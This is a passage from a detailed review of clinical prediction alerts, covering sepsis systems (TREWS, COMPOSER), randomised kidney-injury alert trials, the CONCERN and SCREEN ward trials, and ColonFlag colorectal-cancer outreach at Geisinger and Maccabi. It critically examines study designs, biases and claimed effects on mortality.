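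The same problem affects treatment times. The adjusted median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed than for other patients. But a doctor who has decided that a patient has sepsis will naturally both confirm the alert and prescribe antibiotics, so both actions may result from one decision, which the doctor might have made at the same time without an alert.

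Hopkins could have used a comparison closer to Kaiser's, because TREWS reached its five hospitals at different times over 13 months. It could have compared sepsis deaths at hospitals that had the alert with sepsis deaths in the same months at hospitals that didn't have it yet, including patients whose alerts nobody answered. The estimate would have been imprecise with only five hospitals, but it would not have depended on which alerts doctors chose to confirm.

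The interviews support the idea that involving clinicians in TREWS's design won staff over, but that doesn't establish that it saved lives. Some commentaries read more into the study's result than it supports. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, from October 2026, describes the study as a trial and attributes much of TREWS's advantage over Epic's model to clinicians' involvement. Suchi Saria, who led the project, founded Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology and is partly owned by Johns Hopkins. In NEJM's 2026 podcast *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, she called a strong result on old records only a starting point.

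Randomised evidence on similar alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, and only three measured the alerts' effects in use. The one randomised trial, at a single centre in Thailand, tested a different system. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Results from Hopkins may not carry over to other hospitals. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes difficulties with patients, inputs and outcome definitions in an attempt to move TREWScore, an earlier intensive care model, to a Dutch hospital.

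### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

Most models produce a score for any patient, even if someone has typed a temperature of 3.7°C instead of 37°C. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a neural network that can decline to give a score. It labels a patient indeterminate if their data don't resemble the cases it was trained on. This reduced false alarms by 75% in earlier tests, but an unusual patient who has sepsis may get no alert.

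The University of California, San Diego, switched COMPOSER on in two emergency departments in December 2022. Every hour, it recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours, and a pop-up appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The first answer silences the alert for eight hours and the other two for 12. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, counted 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in more than half of cases and left only 6% of the pop-ups unanswered.

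Boussina and colleagues report a fall of 1.9 percentage points in sepsis deaths. This is the difference between actual mortality over five months with alerts, 9.5%, and the 11.4% that their statistical model forecast for the same months without them. Mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points depend on the forecast that deaths would have risen without alerts. Some rise is plausible, since the alert period ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter, but the forecast's lower limit was 9.8%, not far above the actual figure. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

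The departments also recorded more sepsis, 7.9 cases a day compared with 7.2. The season may explain this, or the alerts may have led doctors to identify milder cases, although the typical severity at diagnosis did not change. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that, when a score is uncertain, uses a language model to check whether another condition, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, fits better.

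### What each design asks of bedside staff

| | Advance Alert Monitor | TREWS | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert first | Remote nurse | Treating clinician or nurse | Emergency nurse |
| How it arrives on the unit | Contact from a colleague | Icon in the patient list | Pop-up in the chart |
| What staff must do | Assess the patient when contacted | Judge whether it is sepsis | Choose an answer, often tell a doctor |
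| Share of cases caught | 49% | 82% | 80% (target) |

Kaiser's system creates the least work for ward nurses and doctors, who don't have to learn to interpret a score. The people who handle its alerts do so every day. This practice seems to matter, since recent experience made Hopkins clinicians more likely to respond. At Hopkins, 1,965 clinicians evaluated 28,243 alerts, an average of about 14 each over as much as two years, which is a light workload but gives each clinician little practice.

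A remote nurse can dismiss an alert caused by a typing error or by a problem the ward is already treating. But the nurse works only from the record, and so has the same limitation that one emergency doctor at Hopkins described in TREWS: it "can't help you with what it can't see". Kaiser therefore still needs a rapid response nurse at each hospital to examine the patient. Escobar doubts that many hospitals could copy the arrangement, since Kaiser spreads the cost of the remote team over 21 hospitals.

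Who receives an alert also affects how early it can be useful. Doctors at Hopkins wanted to see signs of sepsis before they would act, and Henry and colleagues warn that doctors may lose trust in alerts that come too early to verify. Kaiser's alerts concern the next 12 hours and do not require an immediate response. If our patient looks well when the rapid response nurse visits at 9:30, her doctor has nothing to confirm yet, but the remote nurse can keep following her chart through the afternoon.

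## Randomised trials of kidney-injury alerts and ward warning systems

In the Johns Hopkins study, doctors' judgement decided which patients were in each group. Random assignment removes that problem, and researchers have used it repeatedly to test alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. According to *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), about 15% of hospital patients have the injury, and they are nearly ten times as likely as others to die in hospital. The injury causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases.

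### A rule that uses one blood test

Software can detect acute kidney injury from routine blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less. Under the international criteria, a patient has the injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or reaches 1.5 times its lowest value of the past seven days. A third criterion is based on urine output, but most wards record that too poorly for use in alerts.

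Suppose our 70-year-old surgical patient has a creatinine of 0.9 on Monday morning and 1.3 on Wednesday morning. The rise of 0.4 sets off an alert, even though the second criterion requires a level of 1.35. If her creatinine rose steadily from 0.8 to 1.2 over six days, no two-day rise would reach 0.3, but she would meet the second criterion on the sixth day.

This rule produces very few false alarms because it detects an injury that has already begun, rather than estimating a risk as a sepsis score does. Of the 6,030 patients in the 2021 trial, only 11 turned out never to have had the injury, after the laboratory corrected its results. Trials of these alerts therefore show the effects of alerts that are almost always right. However, doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general, so even a prompt response may not help.

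### A warning without instructions

F. Perry Wilson led the first large trial, which was run at the University of Pennsylvania and published in 2015. For 1,201 patients, the system paged a doctor and a pharmacist within an hour, with a link to treatment guidelines. Another 1,192 patients received usual care. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the pages did not change how doctors managed the injury, and patients did no better. The odds ratio was 1.25 for dialysis (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.74) and 1.16 for death (0.81 to 1.68), where 1 means no difference.

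*For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis of the same data, which suggested that alerts might help older patients, women and people with low starting creatinine. In Wilson's next trial, however, the effect of alerts was similar across age, sex and starting creatinine.

That trial ran at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System from March 2018 to December 2019. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient who met the rule, Epic's software randomly assigned the patient to the alert group or the usual-care group. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever anyone who could write orders opened the chart. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the pop-up for that user for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to an order set for blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans but gave no advice on treatment. In the usual-care group, the software recorded the same alerts without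 showing them. The software generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones, or about 38 per patient.

The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Wilson and colleagues had decided beforehand that a 20% relative reduction would justify interrupting doctors, but the confidence interval makes a reduction of more than 7% unlikely.

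Doctors noticed the alerts. They listed kidney injury among the patient's problems in 70% of cases with an alert and 63% without. They also ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with an alert and 34.8% without, a difference of 3.8 percentage points after adjusting for hospital (1.4 to 6.2). But kidney specialists saw about 24% of patients in both groups. The researchers found no sign that the effect faded over the months, as it should have if doctors had applied what they learned from the alerts to the usual-care group and so hidden a benefit.

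### More deaths at two hospitals

Two of the six hospitals were non-teaching, with 765 patients between them. There, 59 of the patients with alerts died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without (8.6%). The relative risk was 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72; p = 0.003). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

A p-value of 0.003 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in a single planned comparison. The researchers had planned to test whether the alert's effect varied between hospitals, and added this test to the protocol before alerts began at the hospitals where harm later appeared. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so chance is much more likely to produce a difference this large in at least one split than the p-value suggests.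 The planned test across all six hospitals gave a borderline p-value of 0.05.

Wilson and colleagues thought chance was an unlikely explanation for the extra deaths. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of comparable patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same as in the usual-care group. This suggests that the usual-care group was typical, but the alert group could still have been sicker by chance. Adjusting for age, illnesses and test results lowered the relative risk to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), so a chance imbalance between the groups probably explains part of the difference.

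The researchers also looked for how the alerts could have caused deaths. They suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but the effect did not shrink when they accounted for fluids, medication, specialist consultations, the type of clinician alerted or the number of other alerts. They could not test their remaining ideas, which were that alerts may distract doctors from more important problems or push them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued, and that large teaching hospitals may have better safeguards against the resulting mistakes.

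The number of excess deaths counts against these explanations. There were about 27 among 379 patients, or 7 in every 100, but the alerts changed treatment for only about 4 in 100 patients across the whole trial. Unless doctors at the two hospitals responded very differently from those elsewhere, the alerts changed too few patients' treatment to cause that many deaths. Chance, combined with a sicker alert group, seems the likelier explanation, though the alerts could have caused a smaller harm.

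The independent board monitoring the trial did not see results by hospital, so nobody could have spotted the problem early. An ethics committee had waived patients' consent on the grounds that an alert carried minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong, a stronger claim than their description of the finding as a hypothesis for others to test.

Later evidence from Wales is reassuring. Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (2025), used regression discontinuity to compare patients whose creatinine had risen by slightly more or less than 50%. Among emergency admissions, the alert changed one-year mortality by an estimated 1.3 percentage points (−3.1 to 4.7). The researchers found no evidence of the harm in non-teaching hospitals that the American trial had suggested.

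### Alerts that recommend treatment

One response to these results was to design alerts that recommend a specific action. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 patients who had kidney injury and were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The pop-up prompted doctors to stop these drugs.

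Within 24 hours, doctors stopped at least one such drug for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without (relative risk 1.08, 1.04 to 1.14). Among patients with alerts, 23.1% had worsening injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 25.3% of those without (0.92, 0.83 to 1.01), which could mean a small benefit or none.

Across the drug classes, larger changes in prescribing did not lead to better outcomes. The alert had its largest effect on blood pressure drugs, which doctors stopped for 71% of patients with alerts and 62% without, but those patients did no better. Doctors already stopped painkillers for 79% of patients without alerts. Only patients taking acid reducers seemed to benefit (0.88, 0.79 to 0.98), yet doctors stopped that drug for just 22% of them, compared with 17% without alerts. The researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for about a tenth of the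 benefit. The alert may have improved these patients' care in some other way, or the subgroup result may be due to chance.

In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), Aklilu, Menez and colleagues replaced the automatic advice with advice from a doctor and a pharmacist outside the treating team. At seven hospitals, the two received the alert and wrote recommendations for the individual patient within an hour. The software then selected at random whether to add their note to the chart. Because the advice was written before this step, the researchers could check how much of it the treating doctors would have followed without seeing it.

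Doctors took 33.8% of the recommended actions when they received the recommendations and 24.3% when they did not (difference 9.5 points, 8.1 to 11.0). Patients had an average of 3.6 recommendations each, so the notes led to roughly one extra action for every three patients. Among the 4,003 patients, 19.8% of those with notes and 18.4% of those without had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (difference 1.4 points, −1.1 to 3.8).

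Trials elsewhere found much the same. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with a care bundle (a standard set of treatment steps) in 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Treatment changed, but outcomes did not improve. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* reports no difference in kidney function among 200 heart patients. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but also more dialysis, and not with fewer deaths.

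Perhaps the alerts come too late, since creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* tested a boosted-tree score that predicts the injury beforehand. When the score was high, a kidney specialist visited the patient to check fluids, drug doses and blood salts. The visits did not prevent rises in creatinine, according to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*. But the trial enrolled only 180 patients at the University of Chicago between 2019 and 2024, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

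### CONCERN and nurses' worry

The creatinine rule uses a result that the patient's doctor can already see, whereas an early warning system called CONCERN uses the pattern of nurses' charting, which doctors rarely notice. Suppose our patient's nurse thinks she looks paler than yesterday. The patient's next readings are due at 6:00, but the nurse takes her pulse at 2:00 and again at 3:00 and adds a comment. Every reading is normal, but the model, a set of boosted trees, treats the extra checks and the comment as signs of worry, and the patient's icon on the patient list turns from green to yellow.

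CONCERN deliberately uses inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicions, so that one nurse's worry reaches the rest of the team. Such inputs were a flaw in the first Epic Sepsis Model. The software updates the icon every hour. Nobody has to respond to it, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 37 of 74 units at four hospitals to see the icons. Across 60,893 admissions, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the icons and 0.95% without, according to NEJM Clinician, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icons (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Sepsis was slightly less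 common (0.93, 0.86 to 0.99), and unplanned transfers to intensive care were more common (1.25, 1.09 to 1.43). The system may help by leading worried teams to transfer patients sooner.

The raw mortality figures overstate CONCERN's benefit, because 12 of the units without icons were intensive care units, compared with nine of the units with them. Adjusting for time in intensive care corrects for this, but not for the way the researchers counted deaths. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later would not count as a death. The icons made such transfers more common, which could have removed some deaths from the count.

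The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss resuscitation earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the icon group than from the other group. Rossetti and colleagues may well have found a real benefit, but comparing all deaths in hospital would test this more convincingly.

### SCREEN and three bedside signs

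The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested a much simpler rule on wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. An alert fired if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and altered alertness. Our surgical patient, with 22 breaths a minute and a pressure of 95, would have triggered it. The alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess patients for sepsis and suggested tests and treatment.

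Every ward began with silent alerts. Between October 2019 and July 2021, the researchers made the alerts visible on one group of wards after another, in random order. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports results for 60,055 admissions. In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones, a difference of 0.0 percentage points (−0.2 to 0.3), but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93).

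The two results differ because most of the visible alerts came later in the trial, when patients were sicker. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The adjusted analysis allows for such changes over time, which is the right approach for this design. But the estimated benefit then depends entirely on the statistical model, and some wards dropped out of the data during this period because they had become intensive care units.

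Nurses acknowledged the visible alerts for about 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for about 72%. Among patients with visible alerts, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those with silent alerts, and 81% started new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72%. If the adjusted result is right, the visible alerts prevented about 140 deaths, or one for every 30 patients who triggered them. Only about 8 in 100 of those patients got fluids because of the alert, and 9 in 100 got antibiotics, so a remarkably large share of the extra treatments would have had to save a life.

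The same adjusted analysis also found possible harms. With visible alerts, the odds were higher for emergency resuscitation calls (odds ratio 1.24, 1.02 to 1.50), new dialysis (1.20, 1.11 to 1.31) and *C. difficile* infection (1.30, 1.03 to 1.65). Extra antibiotics could plausibly cause more of these infections. Because all three increases come from the same analysis as the fall in deaths, accepting that fall is a reason to take them seriously too.

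### Data source, interruption and required action

| Trial | Data used | How staff saw it | What it asked of them | Result with the alert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2015 | Creatinine | Page | Nothing specific | Odds of death × 1.16 (0.81 to 1.68) |
| Yale New Haven, 2021 | Creatinine | Pop-up | Agree or disagree | Risk of worsening, dialysis or death × 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
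| Drug alert, 2023 | Creatinine and drug orders | Pop-up | Stop certain drugs | Same outcome × 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) |
| Kidney advice, 2024 | Creatinine, then expert review | Note in the chart | Follow individual advice | Same outcome +1.4 points (−1.1 to 3.8) |
| CONCERN, 2025 | Nurses' charting | Icon | Nothing | Hazard of death × 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| SCREEN, 2025 | Three bedside signs | Alert in the record | Assess for sepsis | Risk of death × 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |

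Interrupting staff does not seem necessary, since the best result came from an icon they could ignore. A more direct comparison comes from Wales, where seven health boards printed the kidney alert under the test result and the eighth had the laboratory telephone the patient's team. The phone call led to more repeat blood tests and more recorded diagnoses, but neither method affected deaths.

Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a passive display across 10,422 visits. The display used continuous signals from bedside monitors to show how each patient's risk was changing, and it required no response. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* reports that the tool predicted decline accurately, especially when the cause was respiratory, but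 accuracy alone is not evidence that the display helped patients.

Alerts that recommended a specific action changed treatment more than alerts that only gave a warning, but only by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the kidney-injury trials, this did not clearly improve outcomes, perhaps because the recommended actions do little good. The ward systems may have done better because they address conditions that doctors can treat, or because they gave doctors new information. The trials differ in illness, data and response, so they cannot separate these explanations.

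CONCERN and SCREEN randomised whole wards to have alerts switched on, whereas the four kidney trials in the table randomised individual patients. Staff can build a routine around alerts more easily when they are on for every patient in the ward than when half the patients have none. But ward trials are more open to bias, because patients move between wards and the wards differ.

None of the six trials in the table tested a score that combines laboratory results with other data, as most commercial models do. The kidney alerts apply a fixed rule to one blood test, and CONCERN and SCREEN are useful only as comparisons. Trials of combined scores are fewer and include MetroHealth's emergency department sepsis trial and, outside hospital, a trial of automatic liver scores. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026)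 describes a plan to introduce a cardiac arrest score on Korean wards in steps, as SCREEN did.

*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial now under way at four Tennessee hospitals. A logistic regression with 25 inputs, including blood counts, estimates a patient's risk of a blood clot. If the risk is above 3.6% and the patient is not on preventive drugs and has no recorded reason to avoid them, a daily alert suggests prescribing them, which is already standard treatment. The software randomly assigns half of the eligible patients to have the alerts.

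The investigators plan for 2,236 admissions and hope to halve the rate of clots, from 4.3% to 2.2%, which is optimistic. If the drugs prevent half of all clots, the rate would halve only if every patient with an alert received them because of it. If the alerts raised the drugs' use by 10 percentage points, about as much as the kidney advice changed treatment, clots would fall by only about 5%, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

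## Blood counts that flag colorectal cancer risk at Geisinger

Health systems also use embedded risk scores outside the hospital, to find illnesses that take years to develop. ColonFlag, from the Israeli company Medial EarlySign, uses a complete blood count to estimate whether a person may already have colorectal cancer. Doctors order blood counts for many reasons, so the results are often on file. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, has used the score since 2019 to decide which patients overdue for cancer screening should get a call from a nurse.

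### What slow bleeding does to a blood count

A bowel tumour often bleeds in amounts too small to notice. Red blood cells contain iron, so the body loses iron with the blood. When its stores run low, the bone marrow makes smaller red cells with less haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The blood count then shows a smaller average cell size and, eventually, a lower haemoglobin level. It also shows a wider spread of cell sizes, because the new small cells circulate alongside older normal ones. According to *Scope of Artificial Intelligence in Screening and Diagnosis of Colorectal Cancer*, the spread is widest in patients with tumours on the right side of the colon.

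Kinar, Akiva and colleagues (2017) note in *Performance analysis of a machine learning flagging system* that the changes are subtle for many patients. Suppose a 66-year-old man had a haemoglobin of 15.2 g/dL three years ago, 14.6 last year and 13.8 today. All three results are within the normal range for men, so the laboratory marks none of them as abnormal, and a doctor who looks only at the latest one sees nothing wrong. The steady fall is still informative, which is the reason Virdee, Collins and colleagues (2025) give in *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection* for building models that use repeated tests.

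ColonFlag uses age, sex and up to 20 measurements from the blood count. Its gradient-boosted trees combine the latest results with earlier ones, which at Geisinger can go back three years. The software needs at least six red-cell measurements, according to *Prediction of findings at screening colonoscopy using a machine learning algorithm* (Hilsden, Heitman and colleagues, 2018). It fills in missing white cell or platelet values with the average for people of the same age and sex. The developers trained the model on records from Maccabi Health Services, a large Israeli health plan, and on Israel's cancer registry. Medial EarlySign (2023) announced that the diagnostics company Roche would also offer the tool, which is called LGI-Flag in the United States.

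### How much of the accuracy comes from age

*Efficacy of ColonFlag as a Complete Blood Count-Based Machine Learning Algorithm* (Putri, Sujana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and found AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.82. Much of this performance comes from age, since older people are more likely to have cancer. In a British study of blood tests taken 18 to 24 months before diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.78 overall but only 0.58 when the researchers compared people of the same age and sex.

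A model's highest scores can be useful even when its AUROC is low. Most people with early cancer have an unremarkable blood count, but a few have a clearly unusual one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a test in which a blood-count model flagged 3% of a community population and caught 35% of the cancers diagnosed in the next six months.

The score does much worse with polyps, the growths from which most of these cancers develop. Hilsden and colleagues tested it on 17,676 people in Calgary who had a screening colonoscopy and no bowel symptoms or unexplained anaemia. At a specificity of 95%, it caught 8% of those with cancer or a high-risk polyp, compared with the 5% that flagging people at random would have caught. Medial EarlySign's own *LGI/Colon-Flag* warns against using the score to rule anyone out of screening.

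### A weekly list and a phone call

Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe and evaluate Geisinger's programme in *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning*. Each week, the software scores about 450 patients aged 50 to 75 who are overdue for screening and had an outpatient blood count in the past seven days. It flags about 11 of them. At the threshold score of 0.150, the software catches 28% of cancers with a specificity of 97.5%. Geisinger chose this threshold partly based on how many calls its nurses could make and how many colonoscopies its specialists could perform.

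A nurse first reads the charts of patients on the list and removes those who have died, are in hospital or are having chemotherapy. If our 66-year-old is still on the list, the nurse phones to tell him that he is due for a colonoscopy and that "additional analysis" shows he has a higher than normal risk of several intestinal conditions. The nurse mentions cancer only if he asks what the conditions are. If he agrees to the colonoscopy, the nurse books it during the call; otherwise, the nurse offers him an appointment with his own doctor. After three unanswered calls, Geisinger sends a certified letter.

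*Collaboration to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening Using Machine Learning* (Underberger, Boell and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results. Geisinger identified 25,610 patients overdue for screening, and its nurses scheduled colonoscopies for 68% of those the software flagged. About 70% of the scheduled patients had a significant finding, according to ecancer's *Algorithm can detect patients at high risk for colorectal cancer* (2022).

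Both figures are less impressive than they sound. In the longer period that Park and colleagues studied, only 16% of flagged scores led to a colonoscopy within six months. Some patients presumably cancelled or never turned up, and the pandemic delayed others. The later study also counts scores rather than people, so one patient can appear several times, and it may miss colonoscopies done outside Geisinger. Most findings were not cancer, which was found in 6.4% of the flagged group's colonoscopies. Colonoscopy often finds something even in people at ordinary risk. In Calgary, about half of screening colonoscopies found something, mostly small or harmless growths.

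### Colonoscopies and deaths at the threshold

Park and colleagues used regression discontinuity, comparing patients who scored just above the threshold of 0.150 with patients just below it. Flagged patients are older and sicker than the rest, so comparing all flagged patients with all the others would make the programme look harmful. The data covered 62,485 scores from 32,782 patients between July 2019 and December 2022, and 1,521 of the scores were at or above the threshold.

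| | Level just below the threshold | Change at the threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy within 3 months | 2.8% | +6.0 points (2.5 to 9.5) |
| Colonoscopy within 6 months | 5.9% | +6.9 points (2.4 to 11.4) |
| Death within 1 year | 8.1% | −3.8 points (−7.7 to 0.1) |
| Death within 2 years | 14.3% | −6.2 points (−11.5 to −0.9) |

The result for colonoscopies is convincing because a phone call offering an appointment should lead more people to have the procedure, and the estimate barely changes with the method of analysis.

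It also shows that the flags create little extra demand for colonoscopies. With 11.3 flags a week, a rise of 6.9 percentage points means about 0.8 extra colonoscopies a week. Park and colleagues give 1.3, which is closer to the total number of colonoscopies that a week's flagged patients had within three months. Both figures are well below the three to five weekly appointments Geisinger set aside. Nurses' time is the larger burden, since Geisinger allocated 16 nurse hours a week, or about 20 hours for each extra colonoscopy. If 6.4% of the extra colonoscopies find a cancer, the flags lead to one additional cancer being found about every 20 weeks.

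The fall in deaths is much harder to believe. For every 1,000 patients flagged near the threshold, the estimates imply 69 more colonoscopies within six months and 62 fewer deaths within two years. Nine out of ten extra colonoscopies would have to save a life, although only about four of the 69 would find a cancer. Even the low end of the interval, nine fewer deaths, is about twice the number of cancers found.

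The outreach may also have helped patients by bringing forward colonoscopies they would have had later anyway. A more generous calculation therefore counts all the cancers in Geisinger's records, 23 among the 1,521 flagged scores, or 15 per 1,000. If all of them would have been fatal within two years and the programme prevented every death, that would be 15 deaths prevented per 1,000, a quarter of the estimate. Doubling the number to allow for cancers found elsewhere would still explain only half.

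The national projection has the same problem. Park and colleagues calculate that adopting the programme nationwide could save 263,000 lives, presumably over the two years they studied. Colorectal cancer kills about 52,000 Americans a year, so the projection is more than twice the number of deaths from the disease in two years.

### The researchers' explanations

Park and colleagues suggest earlier diagnosis as one reason for the fall in deaths, but their data offer little support for this. Among patients near the threshold who were diagnosed with colorectal cancer, the average time from score to diagnosis was 224 days in the flagged group and 240 days in the unflagged group. The flagged patients' cancers were, if anything, more advanced. With only 13 and 24 patients in the two groups, these comparisons could easily miss a real difference.

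The researchers also mention the removal of polyps, which does prevent cancer. But a polyp usually takes many years to become cancerous, so removing it should prevent very few deaths within two years, and more than half of the estimated fall in deaths had occurred after one year.

Third, they suggest that the programme led to earlier diagnosis of other cancers. The score is somewhat sensitive to stomach, lung and blood cancers, and a nurse's call might prompt a patient to see a doctor who investigates further. But a colonoscopy does not find these cancers, and visits to family doctors and to clinics overall did not clearly rise. Visits to blood and cancer specialists fell by about one per patient over two years, from an average of 1.5 (p = 0.053). Park and colleagues think earlier treatment may have made some of those visits unnecessary.

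### Patients missing from one side

A simpler explanation is how the researchers selected patients. They left out 270 flagged scores because the nurse had read the chart and not contacted the patient, who might, for example, have been dead, in hospital or on chemotherapy. No nurse had read the charts of the unflagged group, so such patients were not removed from it. The selection therefore excluded some of the sickest people from the flagged group only.

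The 270 scores were about one in seven of all those flagged. Suppose 1,000 patients just above the threshold have the same risk of death as those just below it, so 143 will die within two years with or without the programme. The nurses remove 140 patients, 73 of whom will die. Of the other 860, 70 will die, or 8.1%. Mortality appears to have fallen by 6.2 points, although the programme prevented no deaths.

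This example works only if about half of the removed patients die, a high but conceivable share for such a group. The nurses probably removed a smaller share of patients near the threshold than of those with extreme blood counts, so the bias may account for only part of the fall. The bias would also explain why flagged patients saw cancer specialists less often, since the nurses had removed people on chemotherapy.

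The published checks leave the question open. Park and colleagues varied the range of scores, the shape of the fitted lines and the weight given to patients near the threshold, and estimated that mortality fell by 4.9 to 11.8 points. They found no significant jumps at false thresholds. The estimated fall was 6.7 points with one score per patient and 6.8 when deaths in 2020 were left out. But all of these analyses exclude the same 270 scores. Patients on either side of the threshold were similar in age, sex, race and insurance, but none of these shows who was on chemotherapy. A test for missing patients just above the threshold found no significant gap (p = 0.154), but with so few flagged patients it could have missed one. The appendix table meant to adjust for calendar year repeats every estimate from the table with one score per patient, apparently because of a copying error.

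Geisinger could test this explanation by repeating the analysis with the 270 scores put back. It could also look up causes of death, which the researchers did not have. Columbia Business School's *New AI Model Cuts Colorectal Cancer Deaths* claims a fall in cancer deaths in its headline, and MedCity News' *AI can expand access to healthcare but only with human action* (2026) gives the reduction as 43%, but that figure refers to deaths from any cause.

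### Notifying the doctor at Maccabi

Maccabi began using ColonFlag in October 2015, also for people who were overdue for screening. It sent an alert through the health record to the patient's general practitioner, who decided whether to refer the patient, rather than having a nurse phone the patient. Goshen, Choman and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Computer-assisted flagging of individuals at high risk of colorectal cancer*. The Geisinger column below uses data from Park and colleagues, with the number of colonoscopies calculated from their cancer rates.

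| | Geisinger | Maccabi |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 62,485 scores | 79,671 people |
| Flagged | 1,521 (2.4%) | 688 (0.9%) |
| Colonoscopies among those flagged | About 358 (24%) | 254 (37%) |
| Cancers found | 23 (6.4% of colonoscopies) | 19 (7.5% of colonoscopies) |
| Colonoscopies per cancer | 16 | 13 |
| Flags per cancer | 66 | 36 |

Both programmes lost the most patients between the flag and the colonoscopy. At Maccabi, 85% of flagged patients who saw their doctor were referred to a specialist or for a colonoscopy (Ross, 2017, *Patients Without Traditional Cancer Screening Find Allies In Maccabi And Medial EarlySign*). Many flagged patients must therefore have missed either the visit to their doctor or the colonoscopy. Maccabi's doctors also found advanced polyps in 22 people (MobiHealthNews, *Medial EarlySign's clinical validation trial shows promise for flagging colorectal cancer patients*).

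Goshen and colleagues found another 15 cancers by matching diagnosis codes, mostly from care outside Maccabi. That brings the total to 34, or one for every 20 people flagged. The higher total makes the score look more accurate, but it also suggests some of these people would have received a diagnosis without the alert. Maccabi had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how many of the 254 colonoscopies happened because of the alert.

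The table does not show that alerting doctors works better than phoning patients. Maccabi flagged a smaller share with more extreme scores, which should raise the yield. It also counted people, while Geisinger counted scores. Israeli patients may also be more willing to have the procedure, or find it easier to get.

### Price and missing evidence in the UK

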